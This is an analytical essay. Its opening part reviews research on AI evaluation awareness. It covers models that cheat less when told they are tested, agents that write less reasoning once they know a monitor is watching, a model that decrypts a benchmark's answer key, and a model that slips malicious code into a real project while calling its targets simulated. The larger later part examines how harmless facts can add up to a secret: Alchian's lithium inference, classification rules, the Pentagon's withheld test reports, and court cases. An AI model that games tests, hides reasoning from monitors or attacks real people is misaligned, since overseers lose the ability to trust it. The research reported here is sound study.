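The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

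The drop is large, but it comes from one task, which peralice chose because the same line had been especially revealing in earlier work. The line also states what the model would otherwise have had to infer, and it may work as a hint to behave well. Some of peralice's other results suggest that Fable 5.2 recognises such traps unaided. In almost every environment of a benchmark built from them, it hardly cheated without the added line. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model. However, it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring.

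In a related effect reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Their conduct changed in what they disclosed, though not necessarily in what they did.

Removing the suspicion from inside a model should be a better test, since the prompt stays the same. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried this on QwQ-32B and several versions of OLMo 3, all open models that reason in writing before they answer. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences where a model mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning, then held the 5,000 neurons that differed most at their average levels for the sentences that didn't mention a test. This reduced the share of runs in which the models mentioned tests from between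 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Feng and colleagues calculate that the model's written suspicion of a test explains only 4% to 10% of this decrease, and refusals also fell in runs where it had never mentioned a test. Many of the neurons promote refusal directly. When the researchers held the neurons fixed but preserved their contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, and the model still hardly ever mentioned tests. About half of the decrease was therefore a side effect of the method. The rest could come from suppressing a suspicion that the model never wrote down, or from something else that these neurons do.

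That finding makes similar experiments harder to interpret. In its alignment report on one of the Mythos models, Anthropic says that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. The model may have behaved well because it inferred that it might be in a test. The suppressed representations may also overlap with others that restrain deception, as representations of being tested overlap with those for refusal in QwQ-32B.

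Other results conflict. In the studies Donnelly and colleagues review, making a model more or less aware of being tested changed its behaviour by different amounts in different models, and not always in the same direction. One team found that adding thoughts about evaluation to a model's reasoning, or deleting them, changed how often it acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The results may differ because the models do, in which case a result for QwQ-32B is weak evidence about Mythos 5.2.

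Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 does more than count mentions. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal numbers reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive ...". Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The score is a judge's interpretation of what influenced a choice, and the measure doesn't involve changing the awareness to see whether the choice changes. cheema objects that it also leaves out the direction of the effect. A model could get the same score whether it treats a test as a reason for extra care or as a licence to misbehave.

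The online overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding obscure facts on the web, tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt its evaluation data instead of solving the problems. This is about the clearest case of a model acting on an inference that nobody requested, because the model was only asked to answer a question and had to work out that the question came from a test before it could look for the answer key. The overview also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found early versions of Opus 4.6 so aware of tests that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

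A July 2026 incident shows what can happen when the inference is wrong. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

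In the replays, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that its mistaken belief was not to blame for the attack, and the inference it stated may have been closer to an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such conduct as evidence of a real failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

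Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More replays of this kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the model may recognise any replay as a test.

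## How can harmless facts add up to a state secret?

People can infer a strategic fact from harmless pieces of information, just as they can infer a fact about a person. In January 1954 the economist Armen Alchian named the essential metal in the new hydrogen bomb in a memorandum he circulated at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. The metal's identity was secret, and RAND's physicists and engineers had refused to tell him. Alchian concluded that it was lithium using only a government yearbook and a few share prices.

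### The economist and the hydrogen bomb

As Newhard (2014) recounts in *The stock market speaks*, Alchian considered lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up which companies produced them and asked a stockbroker for the companies' recent share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America stood out. Alchian later recalled that its shares rose from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. Within days of the memorandum, the head of RAND told him to suppress it. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a bomb fuelled with lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The test, called Castle Bravo, remains the country's largest nuclear explosion.

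The same method works for many other secrets. An analyst lists the possible answers and finds, for each one, something public that would change if that answer were true. The analyst then checks which of these has changed unusually while the others have not. Alchian only needed investors to have noticed, for whatever reason, that Lithium Corporation was about to sell more lithium, and no one at the company had to talk about bombs.

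Having only four candidate metals helped a lot. Suppose all four were equally likely at first, so that the odds on lithium were 1 to 3, and a price rise like this one was ten times as likely if lithium was the fuel. The odds become 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. With a hundred candidates, the same rise would have brought the probability to only 9%. There was also already a public reason to favor lithium, since the magazine *Popular Science* had called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952 and speculated that it might go into the bombs themselves.

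Alchian's memorandum has not survived, so Newhard reconstructed the study from newspaper records of share prices. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% in the three weeks after Castle Bravo and finished March up 28%, while the Dow Jones index rose 2.3% that month. The shares returned 461% over all of 1954. These figures fit Alchian's conclusion, but most of the gains came after he had reached it.

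Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the months that Alchian had actually looked at. Struby took each company's average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal, subtracted it from the return in each later week, and added up the differences:

CAR = Σ (Rₜ − R̂)

Rₜ is the return in week t, R̂ is the normal return, and CAR is the cumulative abnormal return. Dividing CAR by σ√n, where σ is the usual weekly variation and n is the number of weeks, shows whether CAR is larger than chance would explain. Lithium Corporation's CAR was larger than chance would explain from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a brief dip. But its shares had risen only a little over 20% since August, while Alchian remembered them rising at least fourfold. When Struby ended the baseline period in June instead of July, the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

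Ordinary commercial sales could also have explained the rise. On November 30 the company reported that its revenue per share for the first three quarters was eight times what it had been a year earlier. The abnormal returns began before that report, but some investors may have known about the growth in advance. Alchian could not have told from the prices alone whether buyers expected demand from bomb-making or from ordinary customers. His conclusion was right, but he probably had weaker evidence for it than he later recalled.

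Suppressing the memorandum partly backfired, because anyone who had read it and then heard that the head of RAND wanted it withdrawn had good reason to believe it. Alchian said that the episode made his reputation among RAND's engineers.

### When a collection can be secret

US presidents set most of the rules on government secrets by executive order. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows classification by compilation, in which officials classify a set of individually unclassified items because together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not otherwise reveal it.

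Requiring an additional association rules out collections that only save the reader time. A directory of military bases is more convenient than a hundred separate web pages, but it may contain nothing new. In contrast, a list of spare-part deliveries and a list of ships in port could together show which ships are about to sail, even though neither list contains that fact.

To meet the standards for classification, the association must satisfy four requirements. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The subject must be on the order's list, which includes weapons systems, intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of military systems. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant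 doubt about the need to classify the association, the official must not classify it.

If a single item reveals the association, the rule on compilations doesn't apply. For example, if one delivery record gives a ship's sailing date, an official who wants to protect the date has to restrict that record itself. Even when a collection meets every condition, the order permits classification but doesn't require it. Obama also barred officials from classifying anything to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment.

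Alchian's memorandum shows what such a rule can achieve. Nuclear weapons design has its own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act, but the logic is the same. The yearbook and the share prices were harmless separately, but together they linked lithium to the bomb. The government could plausibly claim control of a memorandum written at RAND, but not of the share prices in the *Wall Street Journal*, so another economist could have repeated the study the next day.

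### Quist's case against classifying collections

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought officials should usually not classify a compilation of unclassified items. He reasoned in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that an adversary who can get every item can also put them together. Classification is expensive, and classifying something anyone can assemble makes people take other secrets less seriously.

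Quist based the argument on a Department of Energy rule called the keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information so that every piece is unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece must stay secret, or anyone could rebuild the picture. Properly unclassified pieces therefore can't reveal a secret when assembled. If unclassified pieces do reveal one, an official should have classified at least one of them.

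To avoid that mistake, Quist asks officials, in a later chapter also titled *Classification of Compilations of Information*, to assume that every reader is an expert in the field who knows all the related information the government has already released. Few human readers come close to that, but a language model with web search comes closer, so the assumption is probably more realistic now than it was in 1991.

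Quist allowed exceptions where the compiler adds something of substance. A clerk who lists the distances between a state's cities adds nothing to the maps, but an expert adds substance by picking out the reliable measurements from a hundred papers or commenting on their accuracy. Officials may classify the result if the expert's contribution is secret in itself or becomes secret when linked with the existing material. Alchian's memorandum belongs with the expert's work, because he chose the candidates and interpreted the prices.

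One part of the argument is unconvincing because it ignores that a clue's value to an adversary depends on which other clues the adversary has. Quist assigns a damage of 1 to the release of an item classified Confidential, the lowest level, and 0 to the release of an unclassified item, so the total damage from any number of unclassified items is zero. But in the earlier example of a medical condition, ten independent clues raised the probability from 1% to 91%, although each one only doubled the odds.

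That example also fits the keystone principle poorly, because no single clue is the keystone. To bring the probability below 10%, an official would have to withhold seven of the ten clues. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, faced this problem in 1959 with shipping and production records. One record revealed almost nothing, but someone with enough of them could calculate important totals. The commission told its staff to classify enough records that nobody could work out a revealing total from the rest.

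It is hard to say how many harmless facts add up to a secret. Quist repeats a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody had decided what to do with a list of 23 silos, or of 499. Some classification guides used the phrase "substantially complete", which one official might take to mean 75% and another 99%.

The Defense Department disagreed with Quist and held that, in unusual circumstances, a combination of unclassified items could contain an "added factor" worth protecting. It had sometimes classified lists of research projects whose individual titles were unclassified, because the lists showed where its research was heading. Yet in 1956 a committee the department had set up called its classification of compilations an "attempt to do the impossible". Courts have since accepted some of these claims and rejected others.

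The disagreement is partly about words. Quist accepted that an ordinary material could become secret once someone linked it to a secret project, but he called this "classification by association" and treated it as a separate subject. Obama's later order requires an "association or relationship", so Quist might have accepted some of the classification it permits. The practical objection remains that classifying the collection doesn't stop an adversary from collecting the pieces.

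Quist considered one more exception, for collections that take a lot of work to assemble. Officials sometimes keep scientific data secret because publishing it would save an adversary years of research. During the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs, they used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline when considering what to release. Quist refused to extend this reasoning to compilations because gathering public facts takes time but no expertise.

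### Language models and the cost of compiling

That rejected exception is close to the worry about AI. The facts are as public as before, but a model can assemble them far more cheaply. Chen's web-searching agent, for example, gathered 96 facts about a person for less than $3. Documents that were safe only because nobody had time to read them all are no longer safe, though a model may change little for documents that a foreign intelligence service was always going to read.

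The US Department of Defense was already discussing in early 2024 whether language models could unintentionally reveal secrets by combining unclassified data. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* quotes Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI. Lugo could not "officially say if it's a problem yet", but he could theorise "pretty confidently" that it might happen, since people had combined unclassified facts in this way before generative AI. Language models worried him more because they work fast and can draw on a vast amount of information.

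Lugo said, for example, that someone might combine several small details about operations to learn where a unit will be and when. He said maintenance manuals and other publications might also reveal more together than the military intended. This information was already outside the Pentagon's systems, so securing those systems would not help. His task force was writing a classification guide for language models, and an interagency team was working on another for the whole government.

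He also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's output when it appears to reveal a secret. The output may be wrong, and checking it can take a lot of work. If officials react only to a correct guess, they show everyone watching that it is correct, as RAND's head did with Alchian.

The problem also arises inside classified networks, where Lugo expected it to be more complicated. Quist had suggested that, in principle, a hundred different Confidential items could do as much damage as one Secret item, the next level up. Quist considered this rule sound but probably unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and so learn more than the clearance allowed. A language model that searches every Confidential document for such employees could make this routine.

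### The missing weapons test reports

On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's weapons testing office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The department said it did so because adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of weaknesses in US infrastructure and defences, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

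Congress created the office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. Troops in Vietnam had died with M16 rifles that jammed, and Congress wanted someone independent to check whether weapons work before the military buys them in bulk. The office reports its findings every year. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the military issues after an FBI background check.

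The office took down the links but left many of the files online. On August 17, eighteen days after the removal, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the old addresses could still open the reports. POGO has since put copies in its own public archive. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny that the old addresses worked and did not say whether future reports would be public.

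On August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, demanding that he restore the reports. In the letter, published by Warren's office (2026), they asked what analysis had led to the removal and set an August 26 deadline for an answer. An August Defense News report on the dispute mentions the deadline but no reply.

The legal objection involves two statutes. Warren and Norcross cite one that requires the testing office's director, when the annual report is classified or contains controlled information, to also give Congress an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". POGO cites the other, which is more directly relevant to a website because it requires the Pentagon to post the reports that it must by law send to Congress. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law, and does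 not see how a wish for better operational security could override these duties.

Critics suspect that the department had another motive, because it had already cut the office. A May 2025 memorandum from Hegseth reduced its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to the letter. Authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes to 173 by the letter's count, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

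Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the reports proved the weapons are "garbage". The removal is weak evidence of that, because a department might also hide a report on an excellent weapon with one exploitable flaw. The staffing cuts are better evidence of reduced oversight, but they don't show why the department removed the reports a year later.

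The Pentagon has restricted these reports before, without mentioning AI. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, it took them off its public website, though people could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Breaking Defense (2022) found that in January 2022 the office cut performance data on more than 20 programmes from the public version of its annual report and kept a fuller version for Congress and the department. The 2022 cuts were closer to Quist's remedy of protecting the items that reveal the secret, although the office had to judge which items those were.

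In 2026 officials described a restriction on access, but nothing they said publicly shows that anyone formally classified the reports. To classify the collection under Obama's order, an official would have had to identify a relationship that the reports reveal only together and be able to describe the damage from disclosing it. The order's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would also have applied. The government has a lesser label, "controlled unclassified information", which the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes as an administrative handling label, separate from classifications such as "secret". In July the Pentagon used it to block a GAO report on the F-35 fighter jet.

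Harmless facts could plausibly add up to a secret. Suppose a radar fails in heavy rain, a certain ship depends on that radar, and the replacement is two years late, with each fact in a different report. An adversary who read all three reports would know when and in what weather to attack the ship. A model could search 25 years of reports for such combinations in an afternoon.

Removing the reports does little to prevent this. Foreign governments have had years to download them, and POGO's archive remains open. Removal could better protect future reports, but it also hides faults in weapons from the voters who fund them.

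In its explanations to reporters, the department cites no test in which a model built such a profile. It could run one by asking a model to find the vulnerabilities of a few weapons from everything public about them, first with the reports and then without them. Experts with access to the classified record could then count the real weaknesses that the model found only with the reports. Publishing the counts would answer Warren and Norcross's question without revealing any weakness.

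### Secrets that nobody asked for

Alchian set out to identify the metal, and the Pentagon is concerned about adversaries who ask a model for weaknesses, so in both examples someone deliberately sought the sensitive information. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a narrow task model producing a state secret that its operator had not asked for. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a government that discovered such a case would have good reason to keep it quiet, and an operator might not notice one.

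Suppose a contractor trains a model only to forecast demand for aircraft parts. Squadrons order extra parts before they deploy, so a model that learned the signs of an approaching deployment would make better forecasts, just as GPT-3.5 could predict distances better once it had connected City 50337 with Paris. The model would output only quantities of parts, but someone might be able to decode the deployment from its representations, and an outsider could learn as much from a sudden jump in the forecast for one base as Alchian learned from the price of Lithium Corporation's shares.

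## Have courts accepted that harmless facts can form a secret?

American courts have mostly accepted that harmless facts can form a secret when the government wants to withhold its own records. They have been less consistent when the government wants to punish or silence someone who put public facts together. In both situations, judges have rarely required officials to show that anyone could infer the secret from the harmless facts.

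### Punishing people who compile public facts

In May 1940 a naturalised American named Heine, who had managed Ford's business in Berlin, returned to the United States and began writing reports on its aircraft industry for Volkswagenwerke, a German carmaker. He used magazines, technical handbooks, letters to manufacturers and conversations with factory employees and attendants at the New York World's Fair. He reported how many planes of each kind the industry was producing, where the factories were and how many people worked in them. He posted the reports to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany. A jury convicted him of conspiring to send national defence information abroad and of conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent.

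In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Hand overturned Heine's espionage conviction. The statute made it a crime to send defense information to the advantage of any foreign nation, even an ally. Hand pointed out that, read broadly, it would make it unsafe to send even a railway map to Britain. He therefore read the statute to exclude anything the armed forces had published or had never tried to withhold. It made no difference that Heine had sorted and condensed the information, because Congress had aimed the statute at the information itself, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use".

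Hand accepted that the reports were useful to Germany. He upheld the foreign-agent conviction, partly because a carmaker that had never built a plane had no obvious use for them. But he seems to have regarded compilation as a convenience for the reader. His opinion does not consider reports like Alchian's memorandum on lithium, which revealed something that none of its sources contained.

The Second Circuit later described its *Heine* ruling narrowly. In *United States v. Rosenberg*, the appeal of the couple convicted of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, it said that *Heine* concerned information the armed forces "had consented to have made public". On that reading, *Heine* gives little protection to someone who compiles facts the armed forces have tried to restrict.

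Norway convicted two researchers for a similar compilation, although they published theirs openly. In 1979 Nils Petter Gleditsch and Owen Wilkes, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, used open sources to write a report on US-financed electronic listening stations in Norway. The stations collected data on Soviet military activity, and the Norwegian government had paid for the research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies*. The courts applied what Norwegian lawyers call the puzzle doctrine, under which a person can reveal a secret by assembling open information into a complete picture.

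The two men stood trial in Oslo in May 1981 and before the Supreme Court in February 1982, as Gleditsch (2015) recalls in *Surveillance Under Control?* The Supreme Court gave each a suspended six-month sentence and a fine of 10,000 kroner, though two of its five judges wanted to send them to prison.

Hand had asked whether the armed forces were withholding the individual facts, while the Norwegian court asked whether the facts were secret once combined. Two researchers who wanted a public debate were convicted under the Norwegian approach, although Hand's approach had let a man whom a jury believed to be working for Nazi Germany escape an espionage conviction.

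Gleditsch told Waage in *A Social Democratic Peace* that he had long objected to Norway classifying military information that anyone could read in American sources. After the trial, he and a colleague compared the two countries' secrecy rules to support the view that the United States kept much less secret than its European allies (Gleditsch and Høgetveit, 1984, *Freedom of Information in National Security Affairs*). If the information was as open as he said, Soviet analysts could have assembled it too, and a prosecution in Oslo could do little to stop them.

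### Stopping an article on the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal court to forbid publication, an order called a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government argued that it could censor even public information that, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find everything the article contained.

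The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. Under this theory, a private citizen could create a secret by thinking about public sources, and then commit a crime by publishing it. Obama's later rule on compilations is narrower, since it applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it.

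Judge Warren granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who gave evidence for the government, said the same. The decision therefore didn't rest only on the combination of public facts.

Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly. He compared this with the work of G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren's reasoning is close to Quist's exception for compilations to which an expert adds something of substance. It also suggests that the argument for secrecy weakens as expertise becomes easier to obtain. If any foreign laboratory can use a language model to pick out the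 relevant facts, suppressing one author's work protects less.

In the end Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe press freedom, but a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. He did not estimate how likely either outcome was. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and at most might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. Without an estimate of probability, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons.

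The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the key concepts, and the reports had stood on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Newspapers and magazines had also printed hints. Warren refused in his second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, June 1979). He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that scattered speculation was very different from one accurate and detailed account. He couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist or intelligence agent had read the reports.

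Warren was right that hints and a full account differ in value. A reader of ten speculative articles doesn't know which to believe, but when the government goes to court to stop an article, it suggests that the article is accurate. RAND's head likewise suggested that Alchian's memorandum was accurate by suppressing it.

No higher court settled the question. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* recounts that other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The case left only one trial judge's preliminary order, which is a weak precedent for censoring a compilation of public facts, especially on a subject less dangerous than the hydrogen bomb.

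### Withholding one piece of the puzzle

Most disputes over the mosaic theory concern government records that somebody wants to see. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can demand a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

Congress meant judges to check such claims closely. As Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not review classification at all. The next year, Congress changed the law to make judges decide each claim afresh, put the burden of proof on the agency and let judges inspect the documents in private. President Ford vetoed the bill and proposed that courts should uphold any classification with a reasonable basis,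 but Congress overrode the veto. A committee report nevertheless said that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement. Schulhofer argues that most courts now apply much the same test that Ford proposed.

Courts took much of their language on the mosaic theory from *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), which did not involve FOIA. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to keep the agency's secrets and then wanted to write about the agency. A federal appeals court required him to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. The court reasoned that a fact may seem trivial to the uninformed but very important to someone with "a broad view of the scene", and that judges are poorly placed to tell which facts are important. Courts also applied this reasoning to people who file FOIA requests, who, unlike Marchetti, have not promised to keep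 secrets.

*Halperin v. CIA* (1980) concerned a request for the amounts that the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the court acknowledged that it was not apparent how these figures could endanger national security. It still let the agency withhold them because each figure, "like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle," might help someone identify a covert transaction when combined with other small leads.

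The Supreme Court endorsed the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two men had asked who carried out research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour that involved at least 185 researchers at 80 institutions. The Court allowed the CIA to withhold the researchers' names under a separate law that protects intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. The Court repeated the passage from *Marchetti* and said the agency's judgement deserved "great deference".

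The claim about institutions in *Sims* was much more specific than the claim about legal fees in *Halperin*. If a university had only one psychologist working on the relevant drugs, the university's name would identify that person, and anyone with a staff directory could check this. In *Halperin*, the CIA only had to suggest that someone unknown might combine the fees with other unknown leads. Later courts have often treated the two kinds of claim alike.

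In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), a Quaker organisation sought the Technical Abstract Bulletin, in which the Defense Department listed research reports. An appeals court accepted that information harmless in itself could be harmful in context, so the department could in principle classify the list even if individual entries were unclassified. That claim is easier to assess than the one in *Halperin* because the judge has the whole collection. An expert can read the bulletin and say whether it reveals where military research is heading.

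Schulhofer gives examples of how far agencies have since taken the argument. In 2005 a court let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947. In *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004), an appeals court accepted that the agency could withhold even information it had taken from public sources. The court reasoned that whoever chose the harmless items for release might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. By that reasoning, the agency can withhold a record without seeing any danger in it. But Schulhofer also cites a federal court in California that rejected a mosaic claim in 2005.

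An earlier executive order on classification counted information as classified if its release would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". Obama's 2009 order dropped those words, as Perlin (2020) notes in *Defense and Deference*, but courts still accept mosaic claims about single records. The 2009 order's rule on compilations gives such claims only limited support, because it requires the collection to reveal something that its individual items do not. An agency that withholds one figure but cannot say what it would reveal when combined with the rest hasn't met that requirement.

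### Detainees and closed hearings

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained hundreds of people, many for immigration violations, and refused to name most of them. Civil liberties groups requested their names under FOIA. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government. The majority accepted that terrorist groups would learn from a full list which of their members had been caught and how the investigation was progressing. It relied on an exemption for law-enforcement records, so the government did not have to show that the names were classified.

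The detainees were free to identify themselves, and some names were already public. The majority answered that a terrorist group could still learn more from a complete list than from scattered names. That is plausible, since a group with ten missing members could see from a complete list which of them the authorities held and which they did not.

Judge David Tatel dissented, objecting that the government had offered broad predictions of harm without explaining why they applied to every detainee, including people with no connection to terrorism. Schulhofer quotes his warning that mosaic reasoning would drastically diminish, "if not eliminat[e]", the role of the courts. Tatel's objection is compatible with the majority's account of how a terrorist group might use a list. If the danger comes from naming actual suspects, the government could have separated their names from those of the other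 detainees, although a list of everyone else might have shown who the suspects were.

Two other appeals courts had split over the same argument in 2002. The chief immigration judge had closed every deportation hearing that the government designated "special interest", and newspapers sued to get in. In both lawsuits the government argued that a terrorist group could learn from open hearings what investigators knew and what they had missed, even if each detail seemed harmless.

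The court in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* accepted that this was a serious danger but struck down the blanket closure. It held that the public has a constitutional right to attend deportation hearings, so the government could close them only as far as necessary. The government could ask the immigration judge to close a particular hearing. Detainees and their lawyers could still tell outsiders what had happened at a closed hearing. The court also worried that the government's argument could justify closing almost any proceeding connected with national security.

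Less than two months later, the court in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* upheld the closure by two votes to one, finding no constitutional right to attend. It conceded that the predicted harms were to some degree speculative, but would not lightly second-guess the Attorney General. It also accepted that deciding case by case could itself reveal sensitive details, because officials might not recognise them until they had been disclosed.

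Both courts heard the same argument, and neither rejected it. The Detroit court made the government show that closing every hearing was necessary, which it could not do. The New Jersey court did not require this, so a plausible explanation was enough. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict.

*Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2019) concerned a FOIA request for records of what the FBI thought about the mosaic theory and how it might use the theory when answering such requests. The appeals court reversed a ruling for the FBI because the agency had not adequately explained how it decided that some files were irrelevant or how it knew that others no longer existed. The decision concerned the FBI's search, so it didn't test the mosaic theory. But it shows that judges can insist on an explanation from a security agency when they feel able to judge the question.

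### A true description and a weak argument

The theory's best-known critics accept its premise. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the theory as a description, which is uncontroversial, from its use as an argument. It becomes controversial when the government uses that general truth to justify withholding a record, silencing a citizen or collecting private data. The fact that some combinations are dangerous doesn't show that a particular record belongs to one of them.

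David Pozen made the most detailed criticism in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he considers the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can prove false. He says they began to use it more aggressively after September 11, and that it conflicts with FOIA's purpose and text. Contrary to the precedents, Pozen argues that courts should scrutinize its use more closely.

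His most damaging objection is that people who request information can't disprove an agency's claim with any evidence available to them. Suppose an agency says a foreign power could combine the CIA's legal fees with other information to identify a covert transaction. If someone shows that the fees reveal nothing when combined with every public document on the subject, the agency can reply that the foreign power has documents of its own. If nobody has ever identified a transaction from legal fees, the agency can say that secrecy is working.

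The government's reply, as Perlin summarises it, is that national security officials can see "the whole picture" and judges can't. This is partly persuasive, because a judge who reads one harmless figure out of ten has no way to know that a foreign intelligence service already holds the other nine. If the government disclosed those nine in court to prove it, that could do more harm than releasing the tenth.

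That reply supports letting a judge see the other pieces in private, but it doesn't show that officials should be exempt from examination. Schulhofer points out that American judges have handled large amounts of classified evidence in criminal trials with no recorded mishaps. Officials also have reasons to prefer secrecy that are unrelated to security, such as avoiding embarrassment. And an official who claims to see the whole picture should be able to describe it to a judge in private.

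### How often judges overrule secrecy claims

Perlin measured how much the government's explanations matter. The study covers federal rulings on Exemption 1 after Obama's December 2009 order, including every relevant ruling found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Perlin scored the government's sworn statements without looking at the outcomes, from 0 for merely repeating standard phrases to 3 for describing concrete harms and explaining how disclosure would cause them. Ten students scored a sample of the statements, and their average scores matched Perlin's.

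| Quality of the government's statement | Rulings | Secrecy upheld | Undecided or more information ordered | Secrecy overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

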